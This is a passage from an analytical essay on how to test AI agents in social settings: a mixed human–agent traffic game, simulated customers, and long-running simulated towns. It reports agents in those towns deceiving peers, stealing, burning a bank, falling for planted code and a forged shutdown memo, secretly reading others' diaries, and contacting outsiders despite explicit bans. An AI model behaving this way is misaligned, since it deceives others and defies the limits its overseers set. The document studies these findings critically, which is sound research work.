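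This variety is a plausible reason the roads stayed balanced, though the experiment doesn't isolate it as the cause. Researchers can easily overlook it if they compare only group results. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) examines a game in which networked players repeatedly decide whether to cooperate. Its agents reproduced the overall course of cooperation in human groups, but they often varied less than people and followed different rules for when to cooperate. A researcher could reasonably conclude from the group totals that such agents are good substitutes for people, and then be badly wrong about a setting where the variety matters.

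### People and agents on the same roads

For the mixed experiment, Ezaki and colleagues placed another 240 people and 240 agents in 24 rooms of 20. Eight rooms had 5 agents, eight had 10 and eight had 15, and everyone received the tip and warning. In the table, imbalance is the average distance between one road's share of the traffic and one half, so 0 means an even split and 0.5 means everyone is on the same road. The first and last rows come from the separate all-human and all-agent experiments.

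| Agents among 20 seats | Imbalance | People taking the tipped road | Average trip, whole room | Average trip, people | Average trip, agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.09 | 51% | 62 min | 62 min | – |
| 5 | 0.07 | 65% | 61 min | 61 min | 61 min |
| 10 | 0.09 | 83% | 62 min | 57 min | 67 min |
| 15 | 0.26 | 91% | 71 min | 44 min | 80 min |
| 20 | 0.47 | – | 96 min | – | 96 min |

Imbalance rose with the share of agents, and people increasingly took the road the agents avoided. With 15 agents, people's trips were little more than half as long as the agents'.

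Neither of the earlier experiments predicts this split. Judging by the all-agent groups, trips would take about 96 minutes, and judging by the all-human groups, about 62. Combining the two doesn't work either. If people in a room with 15 agents still took the tipped road 51% of the time, and agents still took it 3% of the time, about 3 of the 20 players would be on that road. By the travel-time formula, people would then average about 59 minutes and agents about 86. The agents behaved almost as they had on their own, but the people changed. The result was close to what would happen if all five people took the empty road, which would give them a 40-minute trip and the fifteen agents on the other road an 80-minute one.

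When people left the crowded road, they shortened the agents' trips as well as their own. If one agent alone had moved to the road with five people on it, it would have cut its trip from 80 minutes to 44.

People seem to have learned this from their own travel times. In the rooms with 15 agents, they took the tipped road 62% of the time in rounds 2 to 5 and 95% of the time in the last ten rounds. They did not need to know who else was playing, and they knew little about it. They knew from the start that some players were AI-controlled, but when asked afterwards what percentage were, they guessed 63%, 67% and 69% on average in rooms where the true figures were 25%, 50% and 75%.

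An average over a whole room can hide a difference between people and agents. In the rooms with 10 agents, the average trip was the same as in the all-human rooms, so a researcher who recorded only that average would have concluded that adding agents made no difference. But agents' trips were 9 minutes longer than people's. Ezaki and colleagues hypothesise that people who delegate to agents would lose out if they bear the consequences of their agents' choices, but their game does not test this.

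The firm's staff could adapt to its invoice agents in a similar way. If the agents reliably hold any invoice that has no attachment, a hurried sales manager might learn within weeks to attach any document at all. A test with a scripted manager would miss this, and a one-afternoon test with a real manager might miss it too.

*AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) varied the share of agents in groups that repeatedly described things to one another, and found that the groups did not change steadily in one direction as the share rose. It would therefore also be risky to test only a group with few agents and another with many, and assume that the results for other mixes would fall between the two.

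### How much depends on the model and the set-up

The mixed rooms used only GPT-5.4 mini, and other models respond to the warning differently. In all-agent groups built on Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, the warning cut the share of agents taking the emptier road from about 25% to 13%. But these groups never locked onto one road by the researchers' criterion, and the average trip lengthened by only 3 to 5 minutes. GPT-5.4 mini stopped locking onto one road when Ezaki and colleagues turned on its reasoning, though the warning still made trips longer.

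Newer models or more reasoning will not necessarily solve the problem. At the default reasoning setting, groups built on GPT-6 Luna, a newer model, locked onto one road even when they received only the tip, and their trips averaged 92 minutes. With reasoning switched off, the same model did not lock on under either message. The avoidance is fairly general among the models tested, but whether it produces a lasting traffic jam depends on details, such as the reasoning setting, that a buyer of agents could easily overlook.

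The comparison between people and agents is also imperfect because they received the same broadcasts but different instructions. Only the agents' prompt asked them to consider how other drivers might react to the same information. This request may explain some of the difference between agents and people, but it can't explain why the warning had such a large effect on agents, because every agent prompt included the request, with or without a warning. In the mixed rooms, people knew that some players were AI-controlled, but the researchers did not tell the agents that any players were human. An agent that knew about the people might have expected more varied choices and been more willing to try the other road.

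Group composition was also tied to arrival order. The researchers first filled the rooms that needed 15 people, then those that needed 10 and finally those that needed 5, so the people in rooms with many agents may have arrived later or waited longer. Any differences between patient and impatient people probably explain little of the gap in travel times, because once fifteen agents are on one road, nobody on that road can have a trip shorter than 80 minutes, whoever the five people are.

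The statistical evidence that imbalance rises with the number of agents is weaker than it first appears. Ezaki and colleagues grouped the rooms into eight sets of three, and in every set the room with 15 agents was less balanced than the room with 5. If the sets are independent, the probability of a result this extreme by chance is 1 in 256. But some sets shared recruitment sessions. Treating each group of linked sets as one unit leaves only two units, so the smallest possible *p*-value is 0.25. The researchers had also seen earlier results when they authorised the last six rooms. Repeating the experiment on separate days, with people randomly assigned to rooms, would settle the question much better than a more elaborate analysis of the same 24 rooms.

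### Can a model play the person?

Experiments with people are slow. Of the 24 mixed rooms, 18 succeeded at the first attempt, four failed to fill, and a server fault stopped the other two. Many researchers therefore ask a language model to play the person, as in the tests with simulated patients and customers described earlier. Direct comparisons with real users were still scarce according to *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025), but two larger ones appeared in 2026.

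Both use τ-bench, a benchmark for customer service agents. An agent has access to a shop's or airline's database and must follow company policy. A second model plays a customer who wants, for example, to return a purchase. Afterwards a program checks whether the database is in the correct state. Researchers can replace the simulated customer with a person and leave everything else the same, which isolates the effect of the simulation unusually cleanly.

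In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026; not the team behind the PIMMUR audit) had 451 people in the United States play the customers in 165 tasks, then had 31 simulators play the customers in the same tasks. The agent, built on GPT-5.2, succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people. It did better with most general-purpose models as customers, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable ones.

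The customers simulated by GPT-4o were easier to serve than those played by people. Among people, 29% of messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1% for GPT-4o. Polite expressions appeared in 15% of people's messages and 49% of GPT-4o's. In one task, the customer wanted to return an air purifier. The person playing the customer gave only a name and postcode, had to try again after an error, and needed eight turns. GPT-4o answered in full sentences, volunteered that it didn't remember the order number, and finished in three turns. In another task, the agent brought up the wrong flight booking. The person bluntly repeated that it was the wrong reservation, while GPT-4o apologised for not knowing the right number and asked for help.

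This is a serious fault in a study of social pressure, because a simulated sales manager who apologises when the agent makes a mistake puts very little pressure on it.

Four models trained specifically to imitate users or human conversation produced lower agent success rates than human users did. Zhou, Sun and colleagues attribute this to poor role-playing, since the models followed complex instructions badly and one sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent. A simulator can therefore make an agent look worse for reasons unrelated to realism, and one that matches the human success rate may still not behave like a person.

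Prompting did not easily fix the problem. The team told GPT-5 mini to reveal information gradually, push back and show frustration after errors. On 50 tasks, this lowered the share of polite messages from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% among people. But it also made the simulator express uncertainty in 13% of messages, about twice as often as people did. Its overall similarity to people, on a scale from 0 to 100, fell from 70.9 to 64.6. The best simulator scored 76.0, and separate groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7.

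The human figures have limits too, because real customers could well be harder to serve than the participants. The participants were acting out a customer's problem and had nothing of their own to lose. The researchers also kept only conversations that a language model judged to be adequate role-play, which may have removed some of the least cooperative people.

### Which people?

The second comparison found errors in both directions. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) also tested whether simulated customers represent some groups of people better than others. They recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for 18 of τ-bench's shopping tasks, with GPT-4o as the agent. They had chosen the tasks by running the benchmark five times with a simulated customer and picking three tasks at each level of success, from zero successes to five.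 This selection fixed the simulated success rate at 50%. With participants in the United States, the rate was 45.2%.

The differences were larger than these 5 points when tasks were grouped by their success rate with the simulator. Tasks that had always failed with the simulator succeeded 30.8% of the time with people, while those that had succeeded 60% of the time with the simulator fell to 39.0%. Averaged over all levels of simulator success, the two rates differed by 15.1 points.

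Some of this would happen even with a perfect simulator. With only five attempts per task, some tasks will fail all five partly through bad luck, and these will tend to go better next time, whoever plays the customer. Running the simulator again on the 18 chosen tasks would show how much of the 30.8% is due to this effect. Luck is a poorer explanation for the fall from 60% to 39%, because a lucky score of 60% should drift back toward the average for all tasks, which was higher than 39%. However, that fall was measured on only three tasks.

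The agent succeeded in 50.6% of tasks with White speakers of Standard American English and in 39.4% with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The gap remained when Seshadri and colleagues accounted for age, education and experience with AI, and it was nearly 19 points among speakers aged 55 and over. The simulator's 50% is therefore almost exactly right on average for the first group and more than 10 points too high for the second. "Real users" is too vague a target for the same reason that "the real world" is. A firm whose suppliers write in several varieties of English would need to test with people who write in those varieties.

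The choice of simulator matters about as much as these human differences. Across all 115 shopping tasks, replacing Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4.5 as the simulated customer raised the same agent's success rate from 67.0% to 75.9%. Anyone comparing two agents should at least check that both were tested with the same simulated customer.

People's judgements of success can also differ from the benchmark's. In the study by Zhou, Sun and colleagues, people rated as successful 70.6% of the conversations that the program had marked as failures. They rated a third of its successes as failures or only partly successful. Some of these people may have been wrong, since a customer can't see whether the agent has entered the right refund in the database. But the program doesn't check whether the agent explained a refusal properly, which a customer can judge. This is a problem of construct validity,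 and more realistic simulated customers would not solve it.

Simulated users are still useful for comparing many agents cheaply. Zhou, Sun and colleagues suggest starting with them, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check whether the agents' ranking holds. However, a simulator that matches people in a short conversation may not learn as they do over a longer period. In the two-road game, people changed their behaviour over 40 rounds in response to what the agents did.

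### Randomly assigned partners

People and agents had opposite roles in the customer service studies, but in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2025) had them work together, randomly assigning each participant a person or an agent as a partner. The final sample contained 2,234 people. Each team had 40 minutes to make advertisements for a think tank's annual report in a shared online workspace with a chat window. The agent, built on GPT-4o, could send messages, edit the text, and choose or generate images, but could not submit an ad. Participants did not learn what kind of partner they had until the end.

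The teams produced 11,024 ads. People who worked with an agent submitted 50% more ads each than people who worked with another person. A human pair would still have produced about a third more ads than one person with an agent, because the pair has two workers. Independent raters scored the text from the human–agent teams 0.32 points higher on a seven-point scale, and the images 0.14 points lower.

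Ratings are only opinions about ads, so Ju and Aral also tested about 2,000 of the ads outside the laboratory. They ran them in early 2025 on the social network X, where they appeared on users' screens about 4.9 million times. They recorded how often users clicked, what each click cost, and how long those who clicked spent reading the report. Overall, ads from the two kinds of team performed similarly. Better text seemed to bring more clicks and longer reading, and better images a lower cost per click, but Ju and Aral describe these results as marginal and not statistically significant. The clearest practical benefit was therefore that each worker produced more ads, with no obvious loss in performance per ad.

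Random assignment supports these comparisons because the two groups of participants were alike at the start. It gives much less support to Ju and Aral's explanations for them. People with an agent sent more messages about the task and fewer social ones, and within the human–agent teams, those who wrote more about the task made better ads. But the researchers did not assign anyone a style of communication, and people who are good at making ads may also tend to stick to the task. To test the explanation, the researchers would have to instruct a random half of the participants to write only about the task.

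The study also lost teams unevenly. Ju and Aral excluded 83 human pairs, 14% of the total, because one member had dropped out or run out of time. An agent never drops out, so no human–agent team could fail in this way. The remaining human pairs may have been more committed than average. If so, the study understates the advantage of an agent as a partner, at least for a firm whose staff sometimes don't turn up. Because nobody worked alone, the experiment also can't show whether the agent helped people or just hindered them less than a stranger did.

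The ads that people made with the agent were also more alike than those from human pairs. If many advertisers used the same agent, their ads might look the same to readers and lose their effect, much as similar agents crowded the same road. The field test could not detect this because Ju and Aral gave each campaign its own set of postal areas and only five ads to keep the comparison fair. Few readers would have seen enough of the ads to notice a resemblance.

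## What can a long-running simulated world show from a few runs?

The people in the road experiment took about 40 rounds to learn to benefit from the agents' habits. Other social behaviour may take days or weeks to appear, because agents first have to build a shared history, make rules, and find out what happens to those who break them. Researchers study such behaviour in persistent simulated worlds, where agents with memory keep acting long after an ordinary test would have ended.

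In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) describe a long-running simulated world they built at Emergence AI, a New York start-up that develops AI agents. It ran for 15 days in real time. They compare it with Smallville, a simulated village from Stanford that covered at most seven simulated days, and Project Sid, which was set in the game Minecraft and ran for four hours.

### Five towns with the same rules

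Each world is a town with more than 40 locations and ten agents, who have roles such as engineer, scientist or conflict mediator. Each agent keeps a dated record of events, a diary and a list of its relationships. It has over 120 tools for actions such as moving, talking, publishing posts and running code, but some tools work only in certain places. For example, agents have to go to the town hall to vote. A proposal passes with 70% approval and can change the town's rules or punish an agent. Agents lose energy over time and die if they run out, so they have to keep earning more.

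Akkil and colleagues stated in the town's constitution, the agents' instructions and the tool descriptions that theft, violence, arson, deception and hoarding were forbidden. The agents still had tools for punching, stealing and setting fire to buildings.

In four of the worlds, all ten agents ran on the same model. The fifth had three agents on Gemini, three on Grok, two on Claude and two on GPT-5-mini. The table combines figures from the paper and from Emergence AI's announcement, *EMERGENCE WORLD*. A crime is a successful punch, theft or arson.

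| World | Agents alive at the end | Crimes | Articles added to the constitution | Confirmed deceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 32 | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | 12 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 (all dead in about 4 days) | 183 | 0 | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 (all dead within 7 days) | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Mixed | 3 | 237 (paper) or 352 (announcement) | 15 | 12 |

The Gemini world had far more crimes than the Grok world because it lasted much longer, but its daily rate per agent was no higher. Its ten agents lived for 15 days, or 150 agent-days, so its 683 crimes come to about 4.6 per agent per day. The Grok world had at most about 40 agent-days, so its 183 crimes come to at least about 4.6. Claude's 18 deceptions and Grok's 4 are both roughly one per ten agent-days. The GPT-5-mini world had almost no crime, but its agents did very little of anything, including what they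 needed to do to survive.

The company draws its boldest conclusion from the mixed world. According to Emergence AI, Claude agents that were peaceful among themselves "adopted coercive tactics like intimidation and theft" there, which suggests that a safe agent can learn unsafe norms from its peers. The paper's figures are less dramatic. The two Claude agents committed three crimes in 8,168 actions, and one of the two committed all three. Meanwhile the share of Grok agents' actions that were crimes fell from 4.6% in their own world to 0.4% in the mixed one, and the share for Gemini agents fell from 5.3% to 4.2%. If this run is evidence about mixing at all, it is better evidence that mixing reduces crime than that it spreads it. (The Grok agents may also have had the more peaceful roles, which researchers could check by comparing agents with the same role in both worlds.)

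Akkil and colleagues attribute the fall among Grok agents to a "low-violation majority" around them. Later they praise the Claude agents for continuing their research despite a "high-violation majority" in the same town. The first description is more accurate, since two Gemini agents, Flora and Mira, committed 216 of the 237 crimes. But so much happens in one town over 15 days that a researcher can find support for either description.

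The mixed world's crime count rose steeply and then levelled off. According to the announcement, it levelled off when seven of the ten agents died. Those deaths are a simpler explanation than the paper's suggestion that the agents may have developed some restraint.

### Eight towns under attack

A second study began on 29 June 2026, with newer models and three planned attacks. Qubit's *Több AI-ágenst összezártak egy szimulált városban, mire azok felgyújtották a bankot* (2026), the most detailed press account, describes eight towns that started out identical, seven with a single model and one with a mixture. Most ran for 16 days. The Grok town died out on day four, when all its agents had run out of energy, so seven towns faced the attacks:

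- **Day 4:** messages linked to a page that promised free credits and supplied code for the agents to run. A later wave put the code in the message itself.
- **Day 10:** a forged memorandum from the town's administration announced that human lawmakers were preparing to shut down leading AI systems, including the town.
- **Day 13:** a search tool appeared that let any agent read the others' private diaries. A notice openly said that it came from a security breach.

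Agents in all seven towns recognised the first attack and warned the others, according to Inc. Russia. In the Gemini town, one agent correctly named the attack within minutes, but another still used code from the page to raise its bank balance. Three days later, the agent that had used the code burned down the bank, reasoning that a fault in the system would then create new money. The agent that had named the attack later copied the attacker's style to trick other agents out of their credits. In the Mistral town, three agents saved the malicious code in their long-term notes as valuable technical documentation.

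No town checked the forged memorandum before reacting to it. Agents in the Gemini town passed a constitutional amendment 78 minutes after the memorandum arrived, and later voted to dissolve the bank. They also planned to copy themselves into a parallel world that did not exist. Agents in the DeepSeek town investigated and published a correction after 2 hours and 45 minutes. But Qubit reports that over the next five days, agents there treated the shutdown as real in more than 500 queries, including 56 from the agent that had published the correction.

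Reactions to the diary search varied more. Nine agents in the Gemini town ran 185 searches, but one of them ran 140. In the Qwen town, one agent said it would not read others' notes, then did so six times, looking for secrets it could use. Nobody in the GPT-5.5 town read another agent's diary.

In the most surprising episode, which the researchers had not planned, agents in the Claude town studied their economy and concluded that they needed contact with people outside the simulation. They divided up the work, opened public channels, and received replies from four real people. The researchers tried four rounds of restrictions, including an explicit ban in the agents' instructions, but the agents continued. When the researchers closed off outside contact, the agents took a collective vow of silence and exchanged about 81% fewer messages, although their instructions were to keep working. After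 these interventions, the Claude town no longer had the same conditions as the others, so later differences between the towns might not come from the model.

### What a short test would have missed

The first attack still had an effect after the attacker stopped, because the malicious material stayed in memory and no town had removed it. About 46 hours after the campaign ended, an agent in the Gemini town found the link in an old message and tried to open it again. A test that ended with the last malicious message would have missed this. A firm would want to know about such delayed effects, since an invoice agent might save a fraudster's new bank details on Monday and use them on Thursday.

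The towns also developed institutions, which need time to produce consequences. In the mixed world of the first study, the survivors voted to create a new agent called Lux, and the town hall recorded the proposal as implemented. The survivors spent several days on a welcome protocol and a published letter to Lux, but Lux never appeared. The agents had trusted an incorrect official record, which could easily happen in an office too. In a more constructive example, a Claude agent published an analysis of 2,110 logged tool calls on day 12, citing four earlier papers written in the town and making four predictions with probabilities attached.

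A short test can partly show the gap between recognising a threat and acting on it. A researcher could send an agent a fraudulent message, ask what it is, and see whether the agent follows it anyway. The long run adds a record of what happened afterwards, including the saved code and the agent that imitated its attacker. It also mixes two kinds of failure. In the first, an agent runs the code despite another agent's warning. In the second, an agent doesn't act on its own conclusion, publishing a correction and then continuing to treat the false story as true. The firm could address the first failure with better alerts, but those would do little about the second.

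### The company's remedy

Emergence AI concludes that the system around an agent should block harmful actions, and that nobody should rely on the agent's judgement to stop them. In Akkil and colleagues' version, a program checks certain conditions before it carries out a tool call, regardless of the agent's reasoning. The firm could use a payment system that blocks payment of any invoice without a matching purchase order.

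Qubit points out that the company has an interest in this conclusion because it sells services based on the same idea, but also notes that the data are public. The remedy is still sensible for reasons that don't depend on these towns, but neither study compared towns that had such checks with otherwise identical towns that lacked them. The closest thing to a test is the Claude town, where instructions failed to stop contact with outsiders but closing the channel succeeded. That is only one town, and communication collapsed after the channel was closed.

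Both studies changed the model and kept the town the same, so they can't show which features of the town mattered. Agents might steal less if energy were plentiful, or recover from an attack better if old messages expired. *TerraLingua* (2026) is better suited to such questions because it focuses on the environment. Its agents live in a two-dimensional world where they must survive, communicate and reproduce. They can also leave behind artifacts, lasting objects that influence what later agents do. A researcher can keep the model fixed and change ecological conditions, such as how scarce resources are or how long artifacts last.

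### Ten agents are not ten observations

In the second study, the agents in each town developed their own catchphrases. One agent would start using a phrase, and within a few days the others were using it too. In the Mistral town, agents used "the ledger remembers who" 4,927 times, to mean that an agent's past misdeeds would have consequences later. In the Claude town, "name-first" meant taking personal responsibility for a claim. Barkley (2026), in *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment*, reports that the agents developed a language that observers found hard to understand, though these examples look more like office jargon.

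This phrase had a single origin, and a second run might well have produced a different phrase, so treating the ten Mistral agents as ten separate observations would greatly overstate the evidence that Mistral agents like it. Theft and panic can spread in the same way, so ten agents in one world provide less information than ten agents in ten worlds.

A standard formula from survey sampling shows how much less. With *k* worlds of *m* agents each, the effective sample size is

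*km* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the correlation between agents in the same world. It is 0 if they are no more alike than agents from different worlds of the same kind, and 1 if the world completely determines how its agents behave. Take one world of ten agents with ρ = 0.5. The effective sample size is 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.5) = 1.8, so the ten agents are worth less than two independent ones.

| Design | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 1 |
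|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 world of 10 agents | 10 | 3.6 | 1.8 | 1 |
| 1 world of 100 agents | 100 | 4.8 | 2.0 | 1 |
| 10 worlds of 10 agents | 100 | 35.7 | 18.2 | 10 |

Adding agents to one world soon stops helping. If the correlation between agents' outcomes in the same world is ρ = 0.5, even a million agents in one world give no more information than two independent agents, whereas each new world of ten agents adds the equivalent of another 1.8. Estimating ρ requires several worlds of the same kind, so researchers can't do it with one run per model. If an outcome describes the whole world, such as whether the town's bank survives, each world counts as one observation, however many agents live there.

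### What one peaceful town rules out

The Claude world of the first study had no crime in 15 days. To see how much this says about other such worlds, suppose that a share *p* of them would have at least one crime. The probability that *n* independent worlds are all free of crime is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which this probability falls to 5%, which is

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

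| Worlds run, all without crime | Share of such worlds that could still have crime (95% upper bound) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |

One peaceful world therefore rules out very little. Even if 95% of such worlds had crime, a single run would still have a 1 in 20 chance of being peaceful. Showing that crime occurs in at most about 5% of worlds requires 59 peaceful runs in a row. The same arithmetic applies to live trials when the event of interest is rare.

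Akkil and colleagues ran each set-up "several times" and report that the broad pattern was the same each time, though the numbers varied. If "several" means five, and all five Claude worlds were free of crime, the upper bound falls to 45%. However, they publish figures for only one run per set-up, which they chose as representative.

Large differences between models can be detected with far fewer runs. Suppose researchers run three Claude worlds and three Gemini worlds, and every Gemini world has more crime than every Claude world. If the model made no difference, the probability of this result would be 1 in 20, or 1 in 70 with four worlds each. If the models differed as clearly in the unpublished runs as 683 crimes and none, those runs would be good evidence that the choice of model affects crime in this town. They would be more useful than further detail about the representative runs, but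 the paper's list of released logs covers only the representative ones.

A single run is also enough to show that something can happen, which is one of the uses Mook defended. According to Inc. Russia, the second study's researchers warn that they ran each town only once, so their results show that the behaviour is possible but not how often it would recur. Some readers have gone further. Angelo (2026), in *AI agents collude to bypass guardrails, a new study shows*, writes that agents can "easily" team up to get around restrictions, but single runs can't show that this is easy. After the first study, OECD's *AI Agents Commit Virtual Arson and Self-Deletion in Long-Term Simulation* (2026) classed the simulated arson as an AI incident with "real realized harm", which suggests that a vivid story from one run can easily be listed alongside actual accidents.

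All the worlds in the first study had the same ten roles, so 59 peaceful repetitions would put an upper bound on the crime rate for that town but provide little evidence about towns with other residents. Brunswik would have asked for a sample of towns. Live news also complicates repeated runs. Agents in worlds that run side by side read the same headlines, so an alarming story could affect all the worlds at once, while agents in worlds that run months apart read different ones. Researchers can switch the news off, but this makes the worlds somewhat less realistic.

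### What the tools and the judge count

In the first study, an agent could commit a crime only by using one of three tools, including one named "arson_building". The name could act as a demand characteristic by suggesting that arson is part of the game, or the written rule against using the tool could deter an agent. In either case, the count measures how agents respond to clearly labelled crimes, which may be quite different from how they behave when a harmful action looks like ordinary work. For example, an agent in an accounts department would pay a false invoice with the same tool it uses to pay a genuine one.

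The logs do not identify lies, so Akkil and colleagues had the model Gemini 2.5 Flash read every logged action and flag possible deception. They then checked the flags against the town's records of credits, votes and actions.

| World | Flagged | False alarm | Impossible to check | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 29 | 0 | 0 | 18, plus 11 from declared experiments |
| Gemini | 16 | 3 | 8 | 5 |
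| Grok | 8 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mixed | 28 | 7 | 9 | 12 |

The model judge's false alarm rate varied between worlds, which made comparisons between them less reliable than they might have been with uniform errors. All the flags in the Claude world described real deception, while half of those in the Grok world were false alarms. The judge often mistook true reports of theft or arson for fabrications, so it had more chances to make this error in towns with more crime. Without the audit, the Claude and mixed worlds would have looked equally dishonest.

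The audit corrects false alarms but not missed lies. To find those, people would have to read a random sample of the messages the judge did not flag. Some of Claude's lead in confirmed deception may reflect what its agents lied about. Almost all the confirmed cases were agents telling others that they had no credits left when they still had some, which the credit ledger can disprove. In the mixed and Gemini worlds, 17 flagged claims concerned stories within the simulation that no record could settle. The judge also came from the same developer as the Gemini agents and might share their blind spots.

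A researcher also has to decide whether to count attempts, which show what agents are willing to do, or completed acts, which show the damage. Agents in the Grok world made about 25 offers to buy votes, but the audit confirmed only two such deals across all five worlds, and no completed bribes.

Long simulations produce too much text for people to read in full, so they will still need model judges. *TerraLingua* uses one called an AI Anthropologist, which analyses the agents' behaviour and culture without intervening. This judge needs the same kind of checking as any other model judge, and judging whether a culture is becoming more complex is harder than reading a bank balance.

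### New models and the cost of repetition

The second study replaced all the models from the first. Grok towns died out after about four days in both studies, which may reflect something that persists across versions. However, violence and arson dominated the first collapse, while press accounts of the second mention only a lack of energy. Results for OpenAI's models changed much more. The GPT-5-mini agents in the first study died within a week without casting a vote, while the GPT-5.5 agents in the second stood out for leaving others' diaries alone. Akkil and colleagues had chosen cheaper models for the first study and warned that flagship versions might behave differently. They also note that the study can be repeated exactly only if developers keep the old versions available.

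Repetition is also expensive. Running the eight towns of the second study took more than 850,000 calls to models and nearly 50 billion tokens (the short pieces of text that models process), according to Inc. Russia. That is about 6 billion tokens per town, so 59 runs of one town would use nearly 370 billion. At an illustrative price of one dollar per million tokens, those runs would cost about $370,000, and they would cover only one model and one version of the town.

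Shorter runs would help if the first days predicted the rest. Akkil and colleagues think they might, because crime in their worlds diverged within the first week. But they noticed this only after the runs had finished, and a forecast from the mixed world's steepest days would have missed the later levelling-off. A firm could test the idea by running twenty simulated accounts departments for a week, writing down a prediction for each, and continuing a random five for another two weeks. It could also save a department's state just before a forged invoice arrives and restart from there, so that it wouldn't have to simulate the earlier days again.

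## What can be learned from agents on public social platforms?

Researchers who simulate a town have to pay to run every agent in it. On a public platform, the agents' owners pay to run them, and researchers can download millions of posts for almost nothing. But the researchers don't control the agents and often can't tell who or what wrote a post.

The best-known example is Moltbook, which opened in late January 2026. It works like the discussion site Reddit, with posts, comments, votes and topic communities, but only AI agents are supposed to post. An owner typically runs an agent with OpenClaw, an open-source program, and installs Moltbook's instruction files. The agent then reads the site on a schedule, called a heartbeat, and decides whether to write anything.

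Within days, agents appeared to be debating their own consciousness, publishing manifestos against humanity and founding a religion called Crustafarianism. Li (2026) recounts in *The Moltbook Illusion* how commentators took this as a sign of emerging machine intelligence, and argues that people were behind most of it.

### Agents or their owners?

According to Li, the security company Wiz found that Moltbook's database was open to anyone, and the news site 404 Media reported that people could use it to post as any agent. Wiz also found that about 17,000 people controlled the site's 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 each.

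A later count seems to contradict this. In *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) found 106,916 owner accounts on the social network X, almost all of them linked to only one agent each, and concluded that Moltbook had no bot farms. The site had grown by then, and many registered agents never posted. But different X accounts don't necessarily belong to different people, and 71% of these had a default picture and no description. Li found that four Moltbook accounts wrote 32% of the comments collected up to 5 February. When several of them commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart, which suggests a shared script.

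Owners also influence agents without writing their posts. *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes files in which an owner sets an agent's beliefs, topics and posting rules. In interviews for *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (2026), owners said they influenced their agents through source material, general direction and constraints more than by controlling individual posts. One owner's agent described the relationship as "The strategy is fixed; the execution is mine", though owners had also configured how their agents described it.

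A post may come from a person using the agent's account, from an agent whose owner has just told it what to write, or from an agent following standing instructions. The firm's invoice agent would follow standing instructions, so the firm can learn much about it only from posts written that way.

### Guessing authorship from timing

Li tried to use the timing of posts to separate those the agents made on their own from those their owners prompted. An agent that follows its heartbeat should post at fairly even intervals, while an owner can prompt it at any time. For each account, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by their mean. This ratio, called the coefficient of variation, is 0 when the gaps are equal and rises as they become more uneven.

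Two accounts can both post every four hours on average but differ in how regularly they post. If the first has gaps of 4, 4, 5, 4 and 3 hours, the standard deviation is 0.71 hours and the coefficient of variation is 0.71/4, or about 0.18. If the second has gaps of 0.5, 0.5, 12, 1 and 6 hours, the standard deviation is 5.04 hours and the coefficient is about 1.26. Li would class the first account as autonomous because its coefficient is below 0.5, and the second as human-influenced because its coefficient is above 1.

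Li classified 15.3% of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts as autonomous, 54.8% as human-influenced and the rest as mixed. Another 46,094 accounts had posted too rarely to classify. Li therefore found evidence of human influence in fewer than 10% of all accounts.

The method assumes that an agent acting on its own posts at regular intervals, but an agent that chooses when to post will not do so. Suppose an agent wakes exactly every four hours and posts with probability *p* each time. The coefficient of variation of the gaps between its posts is then √(1 − *p*), which is 0.71 if it posts half the time. The method would classify it as autonomous only if it posted at more than three-quarters of its wake-ups.

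Such an agent would still score below 1, so choosiness alone can't explain the 54.8%. However, two events during Li's 14 days could push even a perfectly punctual agent above 1. A security breach closed the site for 44 hours, according to Li. An agent with 20 gaps of exactly four hours and one of 44 scores about 1.5. Then, on 5 February, Moltbook shortened the time between check-ins from a few hours to 30 minutes, as Zerhoudi and colleagues document. An agent that posted every four hours for two days and every half hour for the next two scores about 1.24. Li describes removing gaps under one second, but not correcting for either event.

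Li also calculated the coefficient over shorter periods. From 7 to 10 February, after both events, 39.3% of accounts counted as autonomous. This is consistent with the two events having inflated the original figure, but accounts can also look more regular when there are fewer gaps to measure.

Irregular timing doesn't have to come from a person at all. Zerhoudi and colleagues examined the 100 busiest agents that were still active at the end of their study and found irregular timing in 99. One had performed 58,995 actions, with a median gap of 0.012 seconds, which no person could do. (They counted comments as well as posts, so their figures are not directly comparable with Li's.)

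Li looked for confirmation of the timing method in the content of posts, such as advertising language, and in the owners' X profiles, but neither had a detectable association with timing. Li interprets this as a sign that the measures capture independent aspects of human involvement. But Li had introduced the content and profile measures as signals that should correlate with human influence, and if timing measures human influence too, we would expect some overlap. The content measure was a crude search for key phrases, so it may be the one that failed, but these tests still don't confirm the timing method.

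### The shutdown

Li therefore relies mainly on the shutdown as a natural experiment, an outside event that changes conditions for some participants, allowing a comparison nobody arranged. Moltbook had cancelled every agent's login key. When it reopened on 3 February, 87.7% of the accounts that posted in the first six hours had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li concludes that human-operated agents returned first and that this validates the method.

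But a person had to reconnect every agent, regardless of who wrote its posts, so the order in which agents returned shows how quickly their owners noticed the reopening. Attentive owners may also prompt their agents more often, which would fit Li's conclusion, but they might just as well reconnect an agent and then leave it alone.

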